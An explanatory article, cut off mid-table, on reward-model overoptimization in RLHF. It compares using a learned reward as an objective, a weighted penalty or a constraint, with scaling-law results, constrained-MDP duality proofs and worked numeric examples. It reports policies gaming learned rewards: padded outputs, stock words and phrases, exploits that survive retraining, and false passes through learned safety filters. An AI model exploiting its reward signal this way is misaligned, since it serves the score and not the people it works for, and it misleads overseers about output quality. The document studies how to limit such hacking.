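# Does using a learned reward as a constraint instead of an objective limit overoptimization?

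## What does it mean to use a learned reward as an objective, a penalty or a constraint?

A reward model, also known as a preference model, is a neural network that scores an AI system's outputs by how much people would like them. Developers train it on human comparisons between outputs, then use its scores to train a second model, usually a language model, by reinforcement learning. This second model, called the "policy", produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards the kinds of output that scored highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and is a standard step in making chatbots.

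A learned reward is only an estimate of what people want, and optimizing hard against it tends to exploit the places where it is wrong. One family of remedies limits its role in training. Instead of maximizing the learned reward outright, a developer can use it as a penalty, adding it with a fixed weight to a separate task reward, such as the share of software tests passed. A developer can also use it as a constraint, so that training maximizes the task reward and only requires the learned reward to reach a threshold. Raising the learned reward above the threshold brings no further benefit, so there should be less incentive to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Those mistakes can still matter, because a system can hold the learned reward at a chosen level while the true value, meaning what people would judge with full information, falls.

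### From comparisons to a trained policy

Suppose an annotator sees a prompt x and two outputs, a and b, and marks the better one. The reward model gives every output y a learned score s(x, y). The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

probability that a beats b = 1 / (1 + exp(s(x, b) − s(x, a)))

If two outputs have equal scores, an annotator is equally likely to prefer either one. If one output scores 1 point higher, the probability that the annotator prefers it is about 73 percent, and with a 3-point lead it is about 95 percent. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. The trained network can then score outputs that nobody has compared.

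The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score for one prompt changes no prediction. This doesn't matter to a developer who wants to maximize the score, but it matters a good deal for a threshold. Comparisons alone do not fix what "a score of at least 2" means, and it need not mean the same thing on two different prompts. Training data that labels each response separately can provide a dividing line. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a helpfulness model on 66,000 pairs, but trained its safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses individually labeled safe or unsafe. Many of the experiments on constraints use a cost model, which scores harm or rule-breaking, and the developer wants to keep that score low.

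With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy. The usual quantity to maximize is

s(x, y) − κ log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where π is the policy in training and π₀ the reference policy, the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point, and κ sets the price of moving. There is also a cruder method that changes no weights at all. In best-of-n sampling the system draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, so a larger n does the work of longer training.

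Errors in the score matter more as either process goes on, because optimization moves the policy away from the one that produced the comparisons, which was the reference policy or something close to it. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, attribute the problem to this shift combined with uncertainty about the score, which may be far too high or too low on outputs that the comparison data cover poorly. Training reinforces the outputs that the score overrates, while underrated outputs only become rare.

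### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Tracking the true value through a training run takes an enormous number of human judgments, so they replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy while recording the gold score. Because the gold score is the true value by stipulation, they could measure the true value at any point in training.

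The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, and the stretch past the peak is what the word overoptimization refers to. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that two short formulas fit the gold score's gain:

best-of-n: gain = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (α − β log d)

Roughly, α is the early gain from optimizing and β is how fast that gain decays. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula by trial and error on data up to n = 1,000, then checked it at n = 60,000, where it held. Bigger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

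Simple noise in the learned score cannot explain why the curve turns down. If the score were the true value plus independent, bell-shaped noise, the expected true value would still rise with the score, only at a shallower slope. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the reward model scoring outputs unlike those it was trained on. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so a reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers, and the policy ends up writing answers far past the point where length helps.

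In this experiment, a KL penalty acted like early stopping. It did not change the best gold score at any given KL distance, though this result may be sensitive to training settings. The design is also limited because, as Gao and colleagues point out, the gold model stands in for the labels people would give, and those labels can differ from what people want. The curves do not measure that difference.

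Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, examined the role of data by repeating the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion. In both their theory and their measurements, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the KL budget or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Because of the logarithm, adding comparisons helps slowly. In the bare formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit that data places on the gain by only about 40 percent.

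The problem persists with better policies. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model for 200 steps on reward-model scores alone. In clinical counselling, the learned score kept rising while an outside benchmark peaked at 3.69 and ended at 3.37. About 60 percent of replies came to start with "Okay". In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The benchmark uses language models as judges, so it is also a proxy for human judgment, but its scores declined under three different judges.

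One response to overoptimization is to collect fresh comparisons on the policy's new outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize the policy again. Gao and colleagues calculated that, if their formula's coefficients stayed fixed, splitting a distance d into k rounds would add β d log k to the final gold score, so going from two rounds to four would add only as much as going from one to two. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining without assuming fixed coefficients. They used a 410-million-parameter policy, even smaller reward models, a 7-billion-parameter gold model and four rounds. Retraining helped a lot. Past a KL divergence of about 200, the gold score fell below zero in the first round but stayed positive in later rounds. The best method pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the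 reference model each time, because policies that had overoptimized proved hard to repair. But the improvements faded after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every method they tried.

Baldo and colleagues got a less encouraging result at larger scale. They added about 15,000 pairs targeting the exploits they had found to the original 30,000 and retrained the reward model. The benchmark score again rose and then fell, mostly because of new exploits. The two reward models had nearly identical test accuracy, 78.5 and 78.6 percent, so test accuracy didn't indicate how either would behave under optimization pressure. This was one retraining in one domain, but together with the four-round experiment it suggests that retraining is unlikely to be a permanent fix. The remaining question is how to use a score that will always have some errors.

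### Three places to put the learned score

Let T(x, y) be the task reward and let E stand for the average over prompts and over the policy's outputs. The three formulations are then:

- **Objective:** maximize E[s]
- **Weighted penalty:** maximize E[T + λs], with a fixed weight λ
- **Constraint:** maximize E[T] subject to s meeting a threshold τ

For a cost model c, the weighted version subtracts λc, and the constrained version keeps c below a limit. Any of these formulations can also include the KL term. Ordinary RLHF with a KL budget is therefore already a constrained problem in one sense, but the constraint limits the policy's drift, and training still maximizes the learned score.

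In the weighted sum, each extra point of learned score adds as much as λ points of task reward, however good or bad the output already is. If the reward model overrates an output, the full error, multiplied by λ, goes into the total. Laboratories that use sums have had to limit this problem in other ways. DeepSeek-AI, for example, added rule-based rewards for reasoning prompts to reward-model scores for general prompts. It used the preference-based scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because it had found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking, and it used no learned reward models for the reasoning prompts.

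A hypothetical example shows how the formulations differ. There are four candidate programs for the same request. The task reward is the share of tests a program passes, and the reward model scores code quality.

| Program | Task reward | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: clear, some tests fail | 0.6 | 3 | 3 |
| B: decent, most tests pass | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| C: unreadable, all tests pass | 1.0 | −2 | −2 |
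| D: padded with impressive comments | 0.7 | 9 | −3 |

Maximizing the learned score selects D, the reward model's mistake. So does the weighted sum with λ = 0.1, where D gets 1.6 and B gets 1.0. Now require a learned score of at least 1 from whichever program the system returns. A, B and D qualify, and B wins on tests. The 9 that D collected is worth no more than B's 1. (No fixed weight selects B from this list, although in many problems a weight can imitate a threshold.)

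### What the threshold applies to

The example used a per-output constraint, which requires a passing score, s(x, y) ≥ τ, for every output the policy can produce. Most of the theory, and much of the practice, uses an average constraint instead, E[s] ≥ τ. The two constraints give very different results on the four programs.

Under an average constraint, the best policy returns C eight times in eleven and D three times in eleven. Its mean learned score is exactly 1, as required, and its mean task reward is 0.92, slightly better than B's, but its mean true value is about −2.3. The overrated program's excess score offsets the unreadable code's low score. Exceeding the threshold on an individual output is therefore of no benefit only under a per-output constraint. Under an average constraint, there is no benefit to raising the mean above the threshold, but a single output with an inflated score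 can offset several bad ones.

Something like this happens in real training, and *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls it "safety compensation". Under SafeRLHF, an earlier method that limits average cost, about a third of the samples in each batch were still unsafe late in fine-tuning. The paper's own method left only a few unsafe samples. It replaces each output's cost c, measured relative to the limit, with max(c, 0) and requires the average of these values to be zero. Very safe outputs then count as zero, so they cannot offset unsafe ones.

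*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also uses a penalty that switches on only above the limit, but applies it to the mean cost. Suppose the limit is 0 and two outputs have costs of −3 and +1. The mean is −1, so the penalty is zero even though the second output violates the limit. Penalizing each output before averaging gives 0 and 1, an average penalty of 0.5. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues for enforcing the limit on average because requiring every possible response to meet it makes optimization brittle. That concern is reasonable in training, but at the point of use a per-output constraint is much simpler, since a filter can discard any output that fails.

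However, a learned filter can still pass bad outputs when its model is wrong. If the list included a fifth program that passed every test, with a learned score of 1.5 and a true value of −2, the per-output constraint would select it over B. This program would be a false pass, meaning that it meets the learned constraint but violates the real requirement. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) points out that a learned filter can allow false passes, and that maximizing reward among the allowed outputs may favour them.

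A threshold on a learned score can be a floor (at least τ), a ceiling (at most τ) or a target (exactly τ). If the score measures something desirable, a floor sets a minimum but doesn't stop the score from drifting upwards as a side effect of other training. A ceiling rules out very high scores, where the reward model is least trustworthy, and a target sets both limits. Training usually enforces these constraints through a Lagrange multiplier, a weight that rises while the policy violates the constraint and falls when the policy satisfies it with a margin. Under a floor, the multiplier can fall to zero, which removes the learned score from the update. Under a target, it can go negative, and training then pushes the score back down.

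### Two proposals under one name

"Use the reward as a constraint" can mean two rather different things, because the formula leaves open what T is.

*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2024) still aims to raise the learned reward, but only to a set level. That level is taken from the proxy point, the learned score at which the true value peaks. There is no outside task. Two of the paper's variants replace T with closeness to the reference policy, so the policy stays as near as possible to the original model while its scores reach the floor or hit the target. Another variant maximizes the learned scores under a ceiling. These methods are meant to raise the learned reward only as far as doing so also raises the true value. This requires knowing roughly where the true value peaks, which takes at least some access to it.

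The other proposal is to do a task as well as possible within limits set by a learned model. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) argues for this using Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, which is that people often pursue one main goal and ask only that everything else be good enough. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes a primary reward such as helpfulness, subject to thresholds on other learned scores such as harmlessness. In a small test, the researchers sampled 20 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model and scored them with a harmlessness reward model, whose scores ran from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90 percent of the responses scoring above −12 to be harmless, so raising the score further seemed to have little benefit.

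That test supports calling responses above −12 "good enough" when they are ordinary samples from an ordinary model. It is weaker evidence when a system searches for the most helpful response above −12, because the search may favour the remaining few percent. The test also doesn't match the proposal's formula, because it counts individual responses while the formula constrains averages over the next token. The primary objective is itself a learned reward, and the thresholds on the other scores do not protect it from overoptimization.

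Still, a constraint used this way keeps the same threshold when the task reward is rescaled. In a weighted sum with fixed λ, multiplying the task reward by ten makes the learned score count for a tenth as much relative to it, and a large enough task reward can outweigh any violation. A threshold may also be easier to choose than a weight, since a developer can look at outputs that score near −12 and decide whether they are acceptable.

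The two proposals differ in how much they rely on the reward model outside its training data. Maximizing closeness to the reference policy favors outputs like those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are comparatively reliable. Maximizing a task reward can favor any output that completes the task, including outputs unlike any that annotators have compared, and the learned threshold has to hold for those too. Policies with the same learned score can also differ in true value. In the gold-model experiment, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score than best-of-n did to reach the same gold score, but it later peaked at a higher gold score.

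## Are the three formulations mathematically different?

For an average constraint, there is always a fixed penalty weight at which the constrained solution also maximizes the weighted sum, though other policies can tie with it at that weight. This can fail for per-output constraints, which can select outputs that no weight selects. The formulations also respond differently when the task reward changes, and this is most of what an average constraint offers over a weighted penalty.

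### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process is the standard model of acting over time. An agent in state z takes an action a, collects a reward, and moves to a new state z′ with probability P(z′ | z, a). A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) has several rewards. The agent maximizes the expected total of one of them, and the expected total of each of the others must reach a threshold. With one constraint, on a learned score, the problem is

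maximize J_T(π) subject to J_s(π) ≥ τ

where J_T(π) is the expected total task reward under policy π and J_s(π) is the expected total learned score. The totals usually discount later rewards by a factor γ per step, with γ between 0 and 1.

A language model fits this description. In Moskovitz and colleagues' setup, the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the transition appends that token to the text. When a reward model scores only finished outputs, we can treat the whole output as one action, and this simpler version is enough for most of the argument below.

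In this form the problem is awkward, because a choice at one state changes which states come later, so J_T is not a concave function of the policy. The standard way around this is to describe a policy by what it visits. Its occupancy measure is

ρ(z, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t · probability of being in z and taking a at time t

These numbers sum to 1, and every expected total becomes a plain weighted average:

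(1 − γ) J_T(π) = Σ ρ(z, a) T(z, a)

The same holds for the learned score. Not every set of numbers is a possible occupancy measure, since an agent can only visit a state that it starts in or reaches from another. If μ(z′) is the probability of starting in z′, the requirement is

Σ_a ρ(z′, a) = (1 − γ) μ(z′) + γ Σ ρ(z, a) P(z′ | z, a)

for every state z′. These equations are linear in ρ. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that any non-negative solution comes from a real policy, which one recovers by dividing ρ(z, a) by the total for z. That policy needs no memory of how the agent got there.

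So a CMDP is a linear program. It maximizes a linear function over a region with flat sides, and each constraint on an average cuts off part of that region along another flat side. Altman's *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* proves that, under suitable conditions, this program has the same optimal value as its dual, a companion program whose variables include a multiplier for each constraint. Nobody solves the linear program for a language model, since it would need a variable for every possible text and next token, but it is useful here for proofs.

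### Five possible outputs

The smallest useful case is one prompt with five possible outputs. The numbers are invented.

| Output | Task reward | Learned score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| B | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 9 | 6.5 | 1 |
| E | 2 | 10 | 3 |

The reward model scores A and B correctly and C almost correctly, but it greatly overrates D and E. D is the more dangerous of the two because it also does well on the task.

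A policy here is five probabilities, which are also the occupancy measure. Maximizing the learned score selects E, which has a true value of 3. Maximizing the weighted sum T + λs selects C when λ is below 0.29, D when λ is between 0.29 and 2, and E when λ is above 2. It never selects A or B. D has a higher task reward and learned score than B, so no formulation that favors higher values of both would select B. No single output beats A on both, but a mixture of 4/7 D and 3/7 E has the same average score as A, 8, and an average task reward of 6, compared with A's 4.

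If the average learned score must be at least 7, the policy that maximizes task reward returns D six times in seven and E once in seven. Its average learned score is exactly 7, its average task reward is 8, and its average true value is 1.3. D and E are the two outputs that the reward model overrates the most.

### The price of a constraint

To connect this solution to a weight, write the Lagrangian, which folds the constraint into the objective:

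L(π, λ) = J_T(π) + λ (J_s(π) − τ)

For a fixed λ, the term −λτ is constant, so the policy that maximizes L is the one that maximizes a weighted sum. The maximum value of L, written d(λ), is called the dual function. For any λ ≥ 0, d(λ) is at least as large as the best task reward under the constraint, because L adds zero or more to the task reward of any policy that meets the constraint.

In the example with a floor of 7, d(0) = 10, d(1) = 8.5, d(2) = 8 and d(3) = 11. Each value is an upper bound on what a policy can earn under the constraint, and the mixture of D and E earns the lowest of them, 8. When the lowest bound equals the best achievable value, the problem has strong duality, or a zero duality gap.

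Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that this holds for any CMDP with bounded rewards in which some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Their proof shows that the curve of best achievable task reward against threshold is concave. Averaging the occupancy measures of the best policies for two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, gives a measure that satisfies the same linear equations, so it belongs to some policy. That policy's task reward and learned score are both halfway between those of the originals, so the best task reward at the middle threshold is at least the average of the best task rewards at τ₁ and τ₂. Because the curve is concave, at each point a straight line touches it without falling below it anywhere, and the steepness of that line is the multiplier.

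The multiplier also measures how much task reward is lost for each extra point of required score. In the example, raising the required score by one point between 6.5 and 10 lowers the task reward by 2 points, so the multiplier at a floor of 7 is 2. If the floor were 11, which no output reaches, no finite multiplier would be enough, and an algorithm that kept raising the multiplier until the floor was met would never stop.

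The constrained solution π* maximizes the weighted sum. Since π* meets the constraint, L(π*, λ*) is at least J_T(π*). By strong duality, J_T(π*) equals d(λ*), the largest value L can take at λ*, so π* must attain that maximum. Paternain and colleagues conclude that weights and thresholds trace the same frontier between the two rewards, although no simple rule converts one into the other without solving the problem.

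The analysis also covers neural networks, which can't represent every policy. If the network can come within ε of any policy at every state, its occupancy measure can come within ε/(1 − γ) of the desired one, and the gap stays correspondingly small. This describes what the network could represent and doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

### Ties and mixtures

The proof shows that the constrained solution maximizes the weighted sum at λ*, but other policies may maximize it too. At λ = 2, outputs D and E both reach a weighted total of 22, and so does any mixture of them. An optimizer given that weight could return D alone, which misses the floor, or E alone, which earns a task reward of 2 instead of 8. It returns D at λ = 1.99 and E at λ = 2.01, and no weight makes the six-to-one mixture the only maximizer.

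Szepesvári calls the belief that the right multiplier solves the problem "the scalarization fallacy". For any fixed weight, the weighted sum defines an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that never randomizes, but a constrained Markov decision process may have no such policy. He compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays the three moves at random, every strategy breaks even, but only random play is safe once the opponent can adjust. The multiplier adjusts in a similar way, since it would change as soon as the policy settled on D or E.

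His own example has two states, left and right. On the left, an agent can stay and earn nothing, or move right for a task reward of +1 and a constraint reward of −1. On the right, it can only stay, which earns +1 of each reward. Only the first step counts, and the average constraint reward must be at least zero. Suppose the agent starts on the left three-quarters of the time. The best policy stays on the left with probability 2/3 and earns an average task reward of 0.5. The best policy without randomness always stays and earns 0.25.

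The 2/3 in that answer depends on how often the agent starts on the right. Those starts yield constraint reward automatically, and the surplus lets the policy collect less of it on the left. An average constraint over prompts works the same way. If most prompts are harmless and score well whatever the model does, their scores offset low scores on the difficult ones, so changing the mix of training prompts changes how the best policy treats a difficult prompt. With a fixed weight, by contrast, the best output for one prompt in a one-step problem doesn't depend on the other prompts.

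*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simpler example. An agent moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. From the base it has to go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. Choosing each move by a fair coin toss solves the problem, because the agent then spends a third of its time in each place. But with a weight of 1 on time at the base and weights below 1 on both regions, the best policy spends half the time at the base, which leaves too little for the regions. If one region has the larger weight and that weight exceeds 1, the agent goes there and never leaves. The only other interesting setting is a weight of exactly 1 on both regions. These are the correct multipliers, but they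 make every policy optimal, so maximizing the weighted sum doesn't single out a policy that meets the constraints.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues solve this by training one policy that takes both the ordinary state and the current multipliers as input, so that it learns the best response to any weighting. While the agent operates, the multiplier for each region rises when the agent has spent less time there than required and falls when it has spent more. The multipliers thus record how far behind the agent is in each region, and the agent switches regions when one multiplier overtakes another. They proved that the long-run averages then satisfy the constraints with probability 1, and that the task reward comes within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where η is the step size of the multiplier updates and B bounds how far any single reward can lie from its threshold. In a test on a square map with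 four regions that required 20, 15, 10 and 5 percent of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met the requirements.

This guarantee applies to the run as a whole, not to the policy at any one step. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues stress that one cannot stop at some step and treat the current policy as nearly optimal. This is a problem for language models, because developers normally stop at some step and release the resulting weights. They could instead average all the policies from the run, but averaging neural networks' parameters is not the same as averaging their behavior, and storing every version is impractical. Altman gives a linear program that computes the best mixture of deterministic policies directly, but it helps only when the problem is small enough to write out in full.

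Ties probably matter less in a large problem than the five-output case suggests. Szepesvári cites Altman's result that with n constraints, there is always a best policy that randomizes in at most n states. With one constraint and a million prompts, the policy can give a fixed answer to all but one of them. On seven identical prompts, it could return D for six and E for the seventh, and meet the required average without randomizing. If the prompts differ, their ties occur at different weights, so a small error in the weight changes the answer on only a few prompts. A well-chosen weight then gets close to the constrained solution.

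*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) studies a wider class of goals, convex functions of the occupancy measure, which includes constrained problems. It shows that a single fixed reward function cannot express these goals. Szepesvári takes this as evidence against a narrow reading of Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", the idea that maximizing one scalar reward captures everything we mean by goals. He adds that methods built for a single reward are still largely sufficient, provided something keeps adjusting the weights.

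### Per-output constraints

If every single output must score at least 7, only A and E qualify. A has the higher task reward, so the policy always returns A, which has a true value of 8. The policy could not have chosen A under any weight on the learned score.

A plot of the five outputs, with learned score on the horizontal axis and task reward on the vertical axis, shows why. Maximizing a weighted sum is equivalent to sliding a straight line across the plot to the last point it touches, so it can only select points on the outer edge of the cloud. A lies inside that edge, below the line from D to E, so no weighting selects it. An average constraint also gives a solution on the edge, because it allows mixtures of outputs. A per-output constraint removes every output whose learned score is below the threshold and selects the remaining one with the highest task reward, even if it is not on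 the edge.

The true value does not follow the threshold in any orderly way:

| Per-output floor | Selected output | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or lower | C | 2 |
| Above 3, up to 6.5 | D | 1 |
| Above 6.5, up to 8 | A | 8 |
| Above 8, up to 10 | E | 3 |

A developer who set the threshold at 6 instead of 7 would get the worst output on the list. D meets the lower threshold and has the highest task reward of the outputs that do, so maximizing the task reward selects it. The result at 7 is good because D happens to score below 7, which the formulation doesn't guarantee. If the reward model had scored D half a point higher, D would have been selected at 7 too.

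McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes expectation constraints, which must hold on average, from almost-sure constraints, which must hold every time, and chance constraints, an intermediate option that allows violations with a limited probability. With a floor of 7 and a 10 percent allowance, the best policy returns A nine times in ten and C once. Its task reward rises from 4 to 4.6 and its true value falls from 8 to 7.4. Under a chance constraint, E's inflated score of 10 counts as a pass, just as A's 8 does, so it can't offset a low score elsewhere as it could under an average constraint.

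A penalty can imitate a per-output constraint if it applies to the shortfall rather than the score. If −w · max(0, 7 − s) replaces λs, an output loses w for each point by which it misses the floor. A still gets 4 and D gets 9 − 0.5w, so the penalized sum picks A once w passes 10. The bend at the threshold, which the plain weighted sum lacks, therefore matters more than whether the term is called a penalty or a constraint. The rectified cost used in *Rectified Policy Optimization* has the same bend. But the weight still has to be large enough, and an output with D's task reward that missed the floor by 0.01 would need a weight of more than 500. The required weight grows linearly with the task reward.

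The limiting case is an infinite penalty. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes such a design by Sootla and colleagues for sequential tasks. The design tracks the remaining safety budget as part of the state and sets the reward to minus infinity once the budget is exceeded, with the aim of satisfying the constraint on every run instead of on average. The 2026 paper uses a bounded penalty instead, because its analysis requires finite values.

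Forbidding randomness achieves the same result with one prompt, where the best deterministic policy with an average score of at least 7 is again A. (The duality gap also returns, since A earns 4 while the lowest upper bound is still 8.) It fails over many states because a deterministic policy can still offset a bad state with a good one. Finding the best deterministic policy is also computationally hard. Szepesvári shows that even deciding whether any deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard, because a solver for that problem could also find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once, a classic hard problem.

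The arbitrary zero point of scores trained on comparisons also causes the most trouble for per-output thresholds. If the reward model adds 5 to every score for one prompt, a weighted sum still ranks the outputs for that prompt in the same order, and an average constraint is affected only through the overall mean. With a per-output floor, however, every output for that prompt may now pass, or none may pass if the scores shift down instead.

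### Constraining the score and staying close to the reference policy

Staying as close as possible to the reference policy while keeping the learned score above a floor is ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty, parameterized differently.

Both problems lead to the same family of policies, the exponential tilts of the reference policy:

p_η(y) = π₀(y) exp(η s(y)) / Z(η)

where Z(η) makes the probabilities sum to 1. With η = 0 this is the reference policy. As η grows, the probability moves towards outputs with high scores. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short derivation that uses nothing except the fact that KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when two distributions coincide. For any policy q, the definition of p_η gives

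KL(q ‖ π₀) = KL(q ‖ p_η) + η E_q[s] − log Z(η)

The penalized problem maximizes E_q[s] − κ KL(q ‖ π₀). Substituting the identity with η = 1/κ turns this objective into κ log Z(η) − κ KL(q ‖ p_η). The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when q = p_η.

For the constrained problem, which minimizes KL(q ‖ π₀) subject to E_q[s] ≥ τ, choose η so that p_η has an average score of exactly τ. Every policy that meets the floor then satisfies

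KL(q ‖ π₀) ≥ KL(q ‖ p_η) + ητ − log Z(η)

and the right-hand side is smallest when q = p_η. It is the same policy. Each floor above the reference policy's own average score, and below the highest score available, corresponds to exactly one KL price κ. A floor below the reference average changes nothing, because the reference policy already meets it.

A floor on the average reward across all prompts gives every prompt the same η. A separate floor for each prompt would give each its own η, so a single KL penalty coefficient could no longer reproduce the result.

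Suppose the reference policy returns A 40 percent of the time, B 40 percent, C 10 percent, and D and E 5 percent each. Its average learned score is 6.7 and its average true value is 6.0. Requiring an average learned score of at least 7 shifts the policy slightly, to 45 percent A, 37 percent B, 7 percent C, 5 percent D and 7 percent E, and raises the average true value to 6.2. Maximizing the learned score with a KL penalty coefficient of about 9.6 gives exactly the same policy.

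| KL price κ | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| 9.6 | 7.0 | 6.2 |
| 2.7 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| 1.0 | 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Approaching 0 | 10 | 3 |

The true value peaks near 6.4, at an average score of about 7.6, which is the proxy point in this example. Beyond an average of about 8.4, the policy is worse than the one it started from. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes the same sweep from the reference policy to plain reward maximization, and notes that these tilts give the best possible trade-off between learned score and KL divergence. A policy can therefore have the highest learned score possible for its KL divergence and still be past the proxy point.

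As η increases, the average true value changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true value and learned score under the current policy, so the turn comes when that covariance changes sign. Early on, tilting mostly replaces C with A, and both measures rise. By the time the average score reaches 7.6, C is down to 2 percent, so removing it adds little more, and the main effect from then on is to replace A and B with E. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves the general version, that one can compute the gain in a second reward from tilting towards a first using only samples from the base policy and their scores on both rewards. This is only partly useful to a developer, because the second reward of interest is the true value, which is expensive to score.

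Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the peak the "hacking threshold". They state a theorem that, under broad conditions, the true value along such a path changes direction at most once. That seems too strong as a general rule. For example, four outputs could have scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 and true values 0, 1, 0 and 1, with each output rarer than the last by a steeply growing factor. Tilting would then move the policy through them one at a time, and the true value would rise, fall and rise again. A single peak reasonably describes the measured curves, including those of Gao and colleagues, but a developer who finds one peak can't be certain it is the only one.

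The equivalence is also limited in practice because it concerns the exact optimum, which no training run reaches. Khalaf and colleagues note that even sampling from a tilted language model is infeasible, since the probability of the next token depends on the scores of all possible continuations. They approximate it using best-of-n with n drawn from a Poisson distribution, whose KL divergence stays within 0.007 of the ideal when scores are uniformly distributed.

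Even so, the result implies that µ-PPO, one of Moskovitz and colleagues' methods, has the same ideal solution as RLHF with the right KL penalty and reward-model weights when it sets a floor on each learned score. The methods differ in which numbers the developer chooses. A floor is the better choice if the developer knows roughly the score at which the true value peaks. If the safe amount of drift is easier to judge, a KL penalty or a KL limit makes more sense.

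What the policy maximizes under the floor matters much more, because many policies can meet the same floor and the objective determines which one is chosen. In this example, two policies both have an average learned score of 7. The one that stays close to the reference policy has a KL divergence from it of 0.014 and a true value of 6.2. The one that maximizes the task reward has a KL divergence of 2.6 and a true value of 1.3.

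### Stronger task pressure

The formulations respond differently if every task reward is multiplied by 5 and nothing else changes. With a fixed weight of 1, D previously had the highest weighted sum, at 15.5. After the change, C gets 53 and D gets 51.5, so the policy switches to C and the learned score falls from 6.5 to 3. With an average floor of 7, the policy keeps its mixture of D and E. The two now tie at a weight of 10 instead of 2, so the multiplier rises by the same factor as the task reward and cancels the rescaling. A per-output floor of 7 still returns A. This insensitivity to the scale of the task reward is the clearest advantage of a constraint over a fixed weight. Experiments in safe reinforcement learning have examined how reliably a training algorithm finds the new multiplier.

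The fixed weight ends up slightly better than the constraint in true value. Its policy moves from D to C, which raises the true value from 1 to 2. Under the constraint, the true value stays at 1.3, even though the constraint fully protects the learned score.

The gap between score and value opens further when the objective includes a KL penalty, as it normally does for language models. The full problem is then to maximize E[T] − κ KL(π ‖ π₀) subject to E[s] ≥ τ. For a given multiplier the best policy is again a tilt, this time by the combined reward:

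π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp((T(y) + λ s(y)) / κ)

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, derive this form for several constraints at once. The KL term also does away with ties. As *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) shows, it makes the objective strictly concave, so the best policy is unique, and at the right multiplier the weighted sum and the average constraint have the same single solution. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses this to reduce the whole constrained problem to a search over one number, λ. (Li and colleagues warn that the usual alternating updates may circle around the solution without settling on it, even when it is unique.)

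With κ = 1 and an average floor of 7, the multiplier in the five-output example is about 1.53. A fixed weight of 1.53 gives the same policy, which returns D 44 percent of the time and A and B 46 percent between them. The average true value is 4.0. Then the task reward goes up fivefold:

| Formulation | Weight on learned score | Average learned score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one, original task reward | 1.53 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
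| Fixed weight, task reward × 5 | 1.53 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Average floor of 7, task reward × 5 | 9.5 | 7.0 | 1.3 |

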